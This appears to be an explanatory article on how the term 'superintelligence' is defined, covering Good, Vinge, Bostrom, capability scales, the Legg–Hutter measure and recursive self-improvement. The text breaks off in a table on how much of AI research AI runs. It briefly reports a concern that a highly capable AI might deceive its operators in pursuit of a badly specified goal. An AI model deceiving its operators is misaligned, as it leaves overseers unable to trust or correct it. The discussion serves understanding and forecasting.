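# What "superintelligence" means in the technology industry: capability thresholds, autonomous self-improvement and the dispute over the term

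## Where the word came from and what a definition has to settle

Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical mind, typically an artificial one, that far outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual work. The technical name for the machine version is artificial superintelligence, or ASI. Several technology companies use the word for what they are trying to build. Under an executive order of September 2026, US federal documents now use it for all AI.

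People who keep to the older sense still disagree about what makes a system superintelligent. Some apply a capability criterion, which requires the system to surpass humans across nearly all cognitive domains, however it came to do so. Others apply a self-improvement criterion, which requires AI that makes better AI with little or no human direction. The two ideas have been linked since 1965, when the British statistician I. J. Good described them in neighbouring sentences.

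### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition concerns only what the machine can do.

Good then argued that, because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines". He wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

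So Good treats machines designing better machines as a consequence of ultraintelligence, not part of its definition. In Good's summary of the paper, people would build the first ultraintelligent machine, probably modeling it on the brain and using vast artificial neural circuitry, and machines would design the later ones. The first machine would therefore meet the definition as soon as it was built, before it had designed anything.

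The definition of an ultraintelligent machine supports one round of improvement with almost no further assumptions, but it doesn't establish the long series needed for an intelligence explosion. Suppose engineers build the best machine they can, and it turns out to be ultraintelligent. By definition it is a far better designer than they are, so it ought to be able to improve on their best work, which is the machine itself. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that Good's passage leaves the repetition implicit, with one system creating a second, the second creating a third, and each better at AI research than the last. For the series to continue, each gain has to be big enough to make the next one achievable, even though the next may be harder to find.

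The AI researcher J. S. Hall made a similar distinction. If human intelligence can, given enough time, create its equal, then that equal can create another, but it does not follow that either can improve itself without limit. John von Neumann had met the problem in the late 1940s while thinking about machines that build machines. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) recounts his view that below some critical size an automaton can only make things simpler than itself, while above it the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive". Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, because whether AI research has such a threshold, and which side of it a given system falls on, are factual questions that no definition can settle.

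Good was not the first to think along these lines. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, lists a 1951 text in which Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long, and Good's own 1959 sketch of the intelligence explosion. But the 1965 passage is the one usually quoted, and retellings tend to lose the order of its sentences. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, credit Good with proposing that machines would one day be "smart enough to make themselves smarter", and would then leave human intelligence behind. In that version self-improvement comes first and superiority to humans is the result, which reverses Good's order. Someone who learns the idea from this summary will naturally take self-improvement to be central to it, and much of the later dispute over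 the word comes from merging Good's two sentences in this way.

### Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the prospect its most famous name in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He used "singularity" for the point at which existing models of the future stop working. The cause would be the creation of entities with greater than human intelligence, and he listed four ways this might happen: computers that become "awake", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. Three of the four involve people, and none requires a program that rewrites itself.

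Vinge did expect a runaway afterwards. Once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, he argued, progress will speed up, including the creation of still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. He describes both the intelligence and the runaway as the essence of the singularity, writing in one passage that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity" and in another that the essence is "the intellectual runaway". He had little reason to choose between them, since he thought the first would bring the second. He also said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

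Vinge's passing distinction between "weak" and "strong" superhumanity has turned out to be more useful than his headline term. Weak superhumanity is a mind equivalent to a human one that runs much faster, while strong superhumanity is better in kind, though Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what it would be like. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog thoughts would add up to a single human insight. If not, speed and intelligence are different things, and a definition of superintelligence has to say whether speed alone is enough.

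### Bostrom's definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "superintelligence" the meaning that most later writers start from. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every area, from social skills and wisdom to creativity in science. The definition allows for any method of building it, so it could be one computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and it might or might not be conscious. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

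The vocabulary of self-improvement came three years later, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit organisation for AI research, wrote about "seed AI". This is a program that people build to understand and improve its own design, so that it can grow into something they could not have written directly. The process is now called recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI improves AI and each gain raises the ability to make further gains. Zhang and colleagues read Yudkowsky as requiring that a system get better at improving, not just at its tasks. Ord uses the term far more loosely, including for cases where humans still do almost all of the work or where the gains soon taper off.

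The intelligence explosion is the further hypothesis that this loop would speed up until AI far surpassed humans in a short time. Someone can believe in the loop without believing in the explosion, or expect superhuman AI for reasons other than self-improvement. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) lists self-improvement alongside two simpler reasons: more computing hardware can be added, and transistors are faster than neurons.

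In *Superintelligence*, the book that brought the subject to a wide public, Bostrom (2014) dropped the word "singularity" because it had acquired so many senses and such a techno-utopian air. The book's new definition of superintelligence, as quoted in the *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a series of online notes on the book, was a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" across "virtually all domains of interest". The 1998 version had compared the machine with "the best human brains", whereas this one says only "humans". In a lecture at Gresham College in London, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) quotes another wording from the same book, in which the benchmark is the "best current human minds". Bostrom conceded that this too was vague. A typical adult and the best mind alive are very different standards, and readers can find support for either in the book.

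Bostrom distinguished superintelligence from the stage before it, artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that can do most cognitive tasks about as well as a human, though its definitions vary too. The expert surveys that Bostrom reported used a related term, human-level machine intelligence, for a machine able to do most human jobs "at least as well as a typical human". Respondents in the combined sample treated superintelligence as a separate milestone, giving a 10% chance that it would follow within two years of human-level machine intelligence and a 75% chance that it would follow within thirty. Bostrom thought a fast transition was more likely than they did, and compared AI to a train that might not even slow down at "Humanville Station".

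The 2014 book also split superintelligence into three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, a later instalment of the reading group's notes, summarises:

- **Speed**: the system does what a human mind does, but much faster.
- **Collective**: the system consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it does best on problems that break into parts.
- **Quality**: the system can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, without having to be faster at the things they can do.

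Bostrom argued that each form could eventually produce the others, so in the long run all three could accomplish the same things. In the short run they are different machines with different benchmarks. *Speed superintelligence*, an entry by Pablo in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, uses "a typical human mind" as the benchmark for speed. For the collective form, *Collective superintelligence*, by Leo and Pablo, uses "any current cognitive system". The second benchmark has to be much higher because a good university might already qualify if a large group only needed to outperform one person.

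Speed is the form with the weakest claim to the name. Vinge's example of a sped-up dog mind counts against it, and Wilks objected that enough parallel hardware can always raise raw speed, so it is hard to connect speed itself with any advance in a program's intelligence. Recent modelling has made a related problem with the collective form more pressing. Ord points out that several mathematical models of recursive self-improvement track how efficiently AI does research at a human level, and so describe an "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion" that need not involve any gain in intelligence. The outcome would be an enormous workforce of human-level researchers, which might well count as a collective superintelligence even though no member of it was smarter than a person.

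Self-improvement is not part of any of the three forms, but it appears as a separate step in Bostrom's account of how machine intelligence might develop. According to *Superintelligence 6*, the next set of reading-group notes, Bostrom pictured it passing the human level and then reaching "crossover", the point after which most of the input to its further growth comes from the AI itself. It would later match the whole of human civilisation, and then become a "strong superintelligence". A system that had just reached crossover would satisfy many people who define superintelligence by self-improvement, but on Bostrom's curve it would still be far from strong superintelligence.

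### Five questions

Whoever defines superintelligence has to settle five things. Good and Bostrom settled some of them and left others alone.

| Question | Good, 1965 | Bostrom, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks? | All intellectual activities | Virtually all domains "of interest" |
| Compared with which humans? | Any individual, however clever | "Humans"; elsewhere, the best current minds |
| By what margin? | "Far", with no figure | "Greatly", with no figure |
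| Within what time and at what cost? | Not stated | Not stated, though the speed form turns on time |
| Does it matter how the system improves? | No; better machines are a predicted result | No; crossover is a separate milestone |

The choice of tasks matters more than it seems to. Under Good's "all", one persistent weakness disqualifies a machine that is brilliant at everything else. Bostrom's "virtually all" allows a few weaknesses, and "of interest" allows more, depending on whose interests count. The *Superintelligence Reading Group* ran into the same trouble with "human-level", which could cover anything a person can earn money at or just mental tasks, and it is unclear whether daydreaming counts as a mental task. The notes add that if a machine has to equal humans at every mental skill to count as human-level, many of its skills will be far beyond that mark by the time its worst one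 reaches it, so the first "human-level" machine may look very superhuman.

Good's comparison class, the humans a system is measured against, is stricter than it first appears. The machine must surpass anyone at every activity, so it has to beat the best chess player at chess and the best poet at poetry, though no one person has ever been the best at everything. Each comparison is still with an individual, and neither Good's definition nor Bostrom's addresses whether the machine could beat a well-run laboratory with a thousand staff.

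"Far" and "greatly" don't specify a margin. Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, an encyclopedia entry from 2016, tried to be more precise with a scale for performance within a single domain. A "weakly superhuman" machine beats even the best humans more often than not, and most people never beat it. A "strongly superhuman" machine beats everybody by a significant margin. The top level is "optimal", which means that improvement is impossible. The scale needs this level because a careful child can play a game like noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can far surpass people at it. Read literally, Good's definition is therefore impossible to satisfy. Yudkowsky instead requires strongly superhuman or at least optimal performance across all cognitive domains, which solves this problem but doesn't put a number on "significant".

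Time and cost get the least attention of the five, but they can change whether a system counts as superintelligent. A system might write a better legal brief than any lawyer alive but need a year and a hundred million dollars to do it. It would surpass humans if time and cost were ignored, but it would be useless to a client with a hearing on Monday. The *Superintelligence Reading Group* distinguishes a machine that can match a human at any price from one that can do so at a human's price, and adds that their immediate social effects are quite different. The same distinction applies above human level.

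The fifth question requires different evidence. An examiner could specify the tasks, the human opponents, the margin and the budget, and run the test without knowing the machine's history. But the test would not show whether AI or people designed the machine, or how much the machine contributed to its latest improvement. To determine that, the examiner would need the laboratory's records and a rule for how much human direction is allowed. Good and Bostrom did not need such a rule, because a superintelligence built entirely by people would still qualify under both their definitions.

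## The capability definition: surpassing humans across nearly every domain

Defining superintelligence by what it can do is useful because nobody knows how it will be built. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, large groups of AI agents working together, and recursive improvement. A definition that named one of these routes would exclude an equally capable machine that arrived by a different one.

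*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper largely from the same laboratory, made this neutrality a rule. It reviewed nine definitions of AGI and related ideas and concluded that a good one should concern "capabilities, not processes". A definition that requires consciousness is unusable until scientists agree on how to detect consciousness in a machine. One that requires a brain-like mechanism already looks wrong, since the transformer networks behind modern language models perform well without learning as people do. The paper agrees with Turing that whether a machine can think is a separate question from what it can do, and adds that the second is much easier to measure and matters more for the machine's effects.

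An examiner can also test capabilities directly. Shane Legg, the Google DeepMind co-founder who helped to popularise the term AGI, proposed a two-stage test for human-level AI in the company's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025). The system first takes a large battery of cognitive tests for which typical human performance is known, and a single failure disqualifies it. Then a team spends a month or two looking for any ordinary cognitive task that the system can't do, and its members may look inside the system to find one. If they find none, Legg would call the system AGI for most practical purposes. In principle, examiners could test for superintelligence in the same way by comparing the system with the best people instead of typical ones.

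*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and proposes testing each with tasks that the system has never encountered and that an outside body has audited. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take the same tests under the same conditions, and the resulting profile would show what share of them the system beat on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues caution that even a system in the 99th percentile on all ten would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. This limitation is minor when the standard is a typical person, but serious for superintelligence, because the sample leaves out the exceptional people the system has to beat.

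The other argument for the capability criterion is that it identifies the property that would make a superintelligence powerful. A system that plans and invents better than everyone around it has an advantage over them, whether people or machines wrote its code. Morris and colleagues expect most worries about extreme risks to arise at the top of their scale, where an AI that outperforms its operators on many tasks might deceive them in pursuit of a badly specified goal. They also note that the first country to reach that level might gain a large military advantage.

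But the capability criterion only indicates how much a system could achieve if someone gave it the chance, and leaves open how it would behave. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from capability because developers could build a very capable system and use it only as a tool under close human control. Burnell and colleagues also distinguish a system's capabilities from its tendencies, such as how readily it takes risks.

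### Five levels and a ceiling

Morris and colleagues classify systems by performance and generality. They measure performance against adults who have the relevant skill, so they would compare a system's English writing with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. They divide generality into two categories, narrow and general.

| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow examples | General version |
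|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | Emerging AGI, such as ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | Competent AGI |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator Dall-E 2 | Expert AGI |
| 4. Exceptional | 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | Exceptional AGI |
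| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | Artificial superintelligence |

The ratings are approximate, and most date from 2023. In a later revision, Morris and colleagues renamed Level 4, originally "Virtuoso", but kept its threshold. A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most tasks, so it can perform far above that level on others. In September 2023, the best chatbots wrote short essays and simple code at Level 2, but Morris and colleagues rated them Level 1 overall because the chatbots did worse on most other tasks.

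AlphaFold shows why the scheme needs both dimensions. It predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, and Morris and colleagues judge that it does so better than the world's top scientists. That makes it superhuman, but it has only one skill, so it isn't a superintelligence. A Level 5 general system would do a wide range of things better than anyone, and might also do things that no human can, such as communicating with animals.

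Percentiles stop at 100, so a system that only just beats the best person in each field gets the same rating as one that far outperforms them all. Level 5 therefore doesn't capture the "far" in Good's definition or the "greatly" in Bostrom's. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) had raised a similar objection to using IQ for machines. An IQ score only ranks someone within a group, which works badly when some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude. Measuring superintelligence beyond the top of the human range requires a stronger opponent, an extended human scale, or a scale with no humans in it, and researchers have tried all three.

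### Outperforming a whole research field

Genewein and colleagues use a stronger human comparison, defining an ASI as a system that exceeds what large groups of human experts can do on virtually all tasks and in virtually all domains of human activity. The standard is the best that a large, well-coordinated group recruited from the entire human population could hypothetically achieve, whether through its best member or a team of the ideal size. AlphaGo and AlphaFold don't qualify because each is superhuman in only one domain. The paper uses "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, which is Level 2 in the scheme of Morris and colleagues.

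They illustrate the bar with a hypothetical contest in which tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts work on one problem for ten years, using the technology and knowledge available in 2010. An ASI must reliably outperform them, perhaps in a tenth of the time or less. If the group has 20,000 members, the ASI has about one year to outdo 200,000 person-years of expert work. Good's ultraintelligent machine only had to beat individuals, whereas an ASI in this sense would have to beat a group the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation.

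The 2010 limit is there because people become more capable as their tools, schools and textbooks improve, so a standard based on human performance would otherwise keep rising. In the extreme case, humans could equal an ASI at any task by building one and giving it the job. Genewein and colleagues rule this out by fixing the technology and the time allowed, assuming that the human group could not build an ASI within those limits.

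This is a reasonable way to stop the regress, but it makes the definition much harder to test because nobody can assemble the human side of the comparison. The nearest substitute is what real research fields achieved between 2010 and 2020, but real fields seldom pool their efforts on one problem, their tools improved during the decade, and training a system on their papers would give it the answers. Examiners could still show that a system is *not* an ASI by finding a domain in which a team of experts without modern AI beats it, but showing that a system is one would take a long record of achievements and a good deal of judgement about what people would otherwise have managed.

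A fixed baseline also becomes less relevant with time. A system could beat the experts of 2010 and still add little to what people with good AI tools can do. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the humans in a test should have tools, including AI tools, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, they would compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative. The question of tools also applies to the machine. Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, including their built-in tools. They accept, though it is awkward, that a model then seems more intelligent when engineers build better software around it, much as a person might with a calculator.

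Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition they call "human obsolescence", under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of humans. This definition is attractive because it doesn't need to specify a date for the tools people can use. The comparison includes whatever tools they have, the best of which is the system itself. Genewein and colleagues rejected it partly because it may set the bar far higher, if people working with AI can stay ahead of AI alone for a long time. They also think the name obscures the fact that even a very powerful ASI would need people to steer it towards results that people find worthwhile. The second reason seems stronger, because if humans judge what is useful, adding humans may always improve the results a little, and then no system would ever qualify.

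The year before, Legg, who co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, had said on Google DeepMind's podcast that there were no really good, clear definitions of ASI, and that every one he had come up with had "significant problems".

### The Legg–Hutter score

Genewein and colleagues present their definitions as informal, and they support them with a formal measure that Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. Legg and Hutter started from the idea that intelligence is an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a single number that makes no reference to humans:

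$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

The symbols mean the following:

- **π** is the agent being scored. It can be anything that takes in what has happened so far and produces a next action, including a person pressing buttons.
- **μ** is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle. It sends the agent observations and rewards, and the rewards define the goal.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
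- **V**, with π and μ attached, is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a long random string has no short description.
- **2 to the power −K(μ)** is the weight given to that environment. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.
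- **Σ** means adding up the weighted rewards over all environments, and **Υ** (upsilon) is the total, the agent's universal intelligence.

Some weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones, following Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation of the data. Intelligence tests already reward this preference. Nearly everyone continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

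Specialist systems score low on this measure. Deep Blue earns a very high reward in chess but little anywhere else, and chess is only one environment with a small weight. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that records which actions have earned rewards and mostly repeats the best one. This gives a formal reason for excluding AlphaGo and AlphaFold, since excelling at one task adds very little to a total taken over all tasks.

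The weights have a large effect on the result, as a toy case shows. Suppose that only three environments exist and that two agents, A and B, earn the rewards below. The complexity of an environment depends on a "reference machine", the computer whose programs are being measured. On the first machine, the shortest programs for the three games are 1, 2 and 3 bits long. The second machine has the rules of chess built in, and the lengths are 3, 2 and 1. (Real programs would be much longer.)

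| Environment | Reward of A | Reward of B | Weight, first machine | Weight, second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a biased coin | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Noughts and crosses | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Chess | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

On the first machine, A scores 0.45 + 0.10 + 0.025 = 0.575 and B scores 0.25 + 0.175 + 0.1125 = 0.5375, so A is more intelligent. On the second, A scores 0.3125 and B scores 0.6875, more than twice as much, although neither agent has changed.

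Legg and Hutter argue that the choice of machine hardly matters, because one machine can simulate another, and switching between them adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program. They say that number is small for reasonable machines. But an environment's weight depends exponentially on program length, so a difference of 20 bits, which is tiny for a program, can change the weight by a factor of about a million. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of machine may have practical consequences. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the measure.

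Nobody can calculate the score exactly, whichever machine they choose. Finding K(μ) requires knowing that no shorter program does the same job, and no general method can tell whether a shorter program that is still running will eventually stop with the right answer or run forever. A longer search may find a shorter program and lower the estimate of K, but the searcher can't know in general when to stop. The sum also has infinitely many terms, while any real test covers a finite sample. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, therefore describe the measure as only "asymptotically computable" and say that building a practical test from it is not straightforward.

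Legg and Hutter reply that a definition differs from a test, and they compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, which nobody can fully check. If they instead defined it as one that passes a particular set of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passes them all, and it would count as random. Similarly, if superintelligence meant a high score on a fixed list of AI benchmarks, a developer could build a system to score well on those benchmarks, and it would count as superintelligent.

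The reply defends using an ideal that no one can compute, but it doesn't connect that ideal with human beings. Legg and Hutter did not know how a person would score, and suspected that the human brain might be too specialised to score very well compared with some learning algorithms. If so, a system could outscore people on Υ and still be worse than them at most things they care about. Genewein and colleagues say they don't use the score literally. They suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the set to tasks of current and future human interest, or give those tasks more weight. That would bring the score closer to what people mean by superintelligence, but somebody would have to decide which tasks interest humans.

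The score does place intelligence on a continuum that extends well past humans and ends at AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward. By construction, no agent has a higher Υ. AIXI is uncomputable, so any real ASI would fall short of it. Genewein and colleagues take this continuum to mean that they need not say exactly where AGI and ASI begin, as long as the gap between them is large.

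### Stretching the human scale

Forecasters need a more precise definition because they have to know which event they are predicting. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, says in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) that an ASI's lead over the best humans must be twice as large as the gap between those humans and a median professional on nearly every cognitive task.

To compare the two gaps, the forecasters convert performance into standard deviations, the usual measure of distance from the average on a bell curve. They find the percentile a performance would reach in the human population, then how many standard deviations above the median that percentile lies on the curve. If the median professional is at 0 and the best human is at *s*, an ASI has to be at 3*s*.

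If the best human at some task is one in a thousand, or about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, an ASI would need to be about 9.3 standard deviations above it. On a bell curve, roughly one person in 100 billion billion would reach that level. No real population contains such a person, so the forecasters imagine drawing as many people as necessary from the process that produced the real ones, as if from parallel Earths.

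They also standardise the median professional. In a small and highly selective profession, the typical member may be nearly as good as the best, so doubling the gap would require very little of an ASI. The forecasters therefore imagine that everyone who took the SAT, the American college admissions test, received professional training in the task, and they use the median of that group. In practice, their ASI is a system that, if it arrived in the present day with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States at the required level. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a later revision of the forecasts, keeps ASI as a milestone and announces no change to its definition.

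This is the most precise margin proposed, but it's harder to measure than it looks. No data can show what a one-in-100-billion-billion performance is like, so any estimate assumes that the bell curve holds far outside the observed range. Tripling the number of standard deviations also doesn't triple the quality of a legal brief. The forecasters themselves describe their model's milestones for general capabilities as very rough calculations. The definition is mainly useful for ensuring that people who give different dates for ASI mean the same thing by the term.

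*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) instead takes a system's average lead over a group of experts in each family of tasks and divides it by the statistical uncertainty in that lead. A result of 2 or more is enough to count as superhuman. The scale also requires sustained self-improvement for superintelligence, so it combines the two criteria. The test can show that a lead is real but not that it is large, because adding tasks reduces the uncertainty and raises the result. Suppose the system leads by one point on average, and the lead varies from task to task with a standard deviation of ten points. With 100 tasks the result is 1 and the system fails. With 400 tasks the result is 2 and the system passes, although its average lead is still one point.

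### How much is "virtually all"?

All these definitions allow for a few weaknesses, and most don't say how many. Morris and colleagues decline to set the share of tasks a system must pass. They expect it to be very high but below 100%, because people count as generally intelligent even though nobody is good at everything. They want a "living benchmark" that testers keep adding tasks to. They argue that once a system passes most of it, including the additions, any remaining failures will be too unusual to matter in practice.

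That is plausible when the failures are scattered. It's less convincing for AI systems with jagged capability, which are far above humans at some tasks and below them at others, because their failures may have a common cause. A system that couldn't learn from experience might pass 97% of a benchmark made of short tasks and still be unable to run a project for a year. Morris and colleagues partly guard against this by emphasizing tests of whether a system can learn new skills. They also point out that the order in which a system acquires skills can matter for safety, for example if it masters chemical engineering before ethical reasoning.

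A percentage also depends on how the examiner divides up the tasks. If medicine counts as fifty specialities and persuasion as one task, a system that fails at persuasion loses very little. It would lose far more if persuasion were split into fifty tasks and medicine counted as one. This is the same weighting problem as in the toy case, but it's harder to see because counting every task equally doesn't look like a choice of weights.

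The AI Futures Project's figure of 95% of remote jobs is more concrete than "virtually all". Counting jobs has an advantage over counting tasks, because a weakness that matters in many jobs will disqualify the system from those jobs. But it leaves out anything people don't do remotely for pay, including much of raising a child or leading a political movement.

Grading generality might help. The philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised Morris and colleagues for treating generality as all or nothing, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) proposes five levels instead. An agent at the fourth level operates across the majority of human cognitive domains, and one at the fifth can do every human cognitive task in all of them. The "virtually all" in the usual definition of superintelligence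 falls between these two levels, so even this finer scale has no level that matches it.

Physical work is the largest category in dispute. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, dismisses AGI as a vague term, partly because a dangerous system might fail to qualify only for being unable to fold clothes or drive a car. It prefers "superintelligence", for systems "vastly more capable than humans at virtually all tasks". But folding clothes and driving are also tasks, and "virtually all" leaves it unclear whether a machine that can do neither would qualify. Morris and colleagues avoid the problem by making physical ability optional, and the AI Futures Project does so by counting only remote jobs.

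### One system or many

Measuring machines against groups of people raises the question of what counts as one machine. Bostrom excluded companies from superintelligence because they are not single intellects. A company staffed by copies of one AI model is harder to classify, because its members could start with identical memories, pass on what they learn almost without loss, and stop and restart as the work requires. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances working in parallel. They say they set the threshold at the level of large groups of experts to avoid having to distinguish individuals from collectives.

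Under the standard of Genewein and colleagues, a system cannot qualify just by beating a lone expert, but it might qualify by running many copies. Suppose a model is exactly as good as a top human expert at everything. A million coordinated copies might well outdo 20,000 human experts within a year, and together they would be an ASI by that standard. They would still fall far short of the AI Futures Project's definition, which requires work far better than any person's, unless working together also raised the quality of their best work.

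| | Morris and colleagues | AI Futures Project | Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Every individual | The best humans | Large groups of experts |
| Margin | Any | Twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional | Reliably better, in about a tenth of the time |
| Tasks | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Virtually all cognitive tasks; in practice, 95% of US remote jobs | Virtually all tasks and domains of human activity |
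| Resources for the system | Not stated | Those of a large technology company, with three months to prepare | Not stated |

The differences matter most for a system that narrowly beats the best individual at nearly everything, and whose copies gain little from working together. Morris and colleagues would class it as a superintelligence, while Genewein and colleagues would place it between AGI and ASI. Genewein and colleagues grant that even a system that only matched human experts across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, but they don't name that stage. The AI Futures Project uses "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI" for a system at least as good as the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and treats ASI as a later milestone.

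## The self-improvement definition: AI that builds better AI without people

Some companies include self-improvement in their descriptions of superintelligence. Recursive, an AI start-up, emerged from secrecy in May 2026 at a valuation of $4.65 billion. In Amazon's *Recursive Signs $410 Million Multi-Year Collaboration with AWS to Scale Self-Improving AI* (2026), it describes itself as "building recursive self-improving superintelligence to automate knowledge discovery". In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the AI researcher Vincent Conitzer quotes the company's promise, on its website, of "safe, self-improving superintelligence".

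Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, gave a fuller account in a September 2025 keynote. In the English transcript in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, Wu describes ASI as intelligence that "surpasses human cognition and is capable of self-iteration and evolution", and sets out three stages leading to it. AI first learns from what people have written. It then acts in the world on their behalf, the stage Wu said AI was at in 2025. In the last stage, "self-iteration", models learn directly from raw data about the physical world, build their own training infrastructure and upgrade their own designs. That November, according to zhangxinyue (2025) in *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud*, Wu called the stages intelligent emergence, AGI and ASI, so the third stage was now ASI itself instead of self-iteration.

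Wu's definition requires a system to meet two conditions. Recursive's phrase is ambiguous because "self-improving" could define superintelligence or only describe the kind the company wants to build. The pure form of the self-improvement criterion involves no comparison with humans.

### Why self-improvement could be the dividing line

Defining superintelligence as AI that can build better AI without people is less arbitrary than picking a point on a capability scale. Forecasters who say superintelligence begins when AI can do 95% of remote jobs could as easily have chosen 90% or 99%. Under the self-improvement definition, the line falls where AI can do every essential part of AI research, so progress would continue even if people stopped working on it.

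Zhang and colleagues use a scale by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Its most important boundary is in a similar place, between "weak" and "strong" recursive self-improvement. In the weak form, a system gets better at its tasks but its method of improvement stays fixed, so the gains shrink. In the strong form, the method improves too. Zhang and colleagues judge that no deployed system has convincingly achieved the strong form.

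A laboratory can also track the shift to AI-led research as it happens, by recording whether people or AI systems proposed the experiments, wrote the code and decided that the results were good enough to use. This is more practical than testing an AI against a whole research field, which no one can recruit. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) uses internal records of this kind to place the company on a scale that runs from chatbots supplying snippets of code to "closing the loop", when AI agents build and train models themselves. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, points out that outsiders can see the most advanced work only through what the leading laboratories choose to publish.

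The best argument for the criterion is that AI could improve faster once people are no longer needed to develop it. Anthropic expects that the pace of development would then depend entirely on computing power and on how quickly AI finds ways to use it more efficiently. At present it also depends on people, who take decades to educate. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that maintaining Moore's law, the long-running exponential improvement in computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If AI research gets harder too, a company whose researchers are AI systems could run 18 times as many of them within hours by taking chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones.

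### How much of the loop AI has to run

"AI that builds AI" covers very different arrangements, and it helps to ask of each what would happen if the people left.

| Degree | What AI does | What people do | If the people left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assists researchers | Writes code and runs experiments that people specify | Choose the problems, design the work, judge the results | Progress would stop |
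| AI does most of the research | Designs, runs and analyses most experiments | Set directions and approve major steps | Progress would stall when the approved work ran out |
| AI runs the whole loop | Chooses problems, then builds, trains and tests its successor | Supply chips and electricity, and oversee the process | Progress would continue for as long as the hardware lasted |

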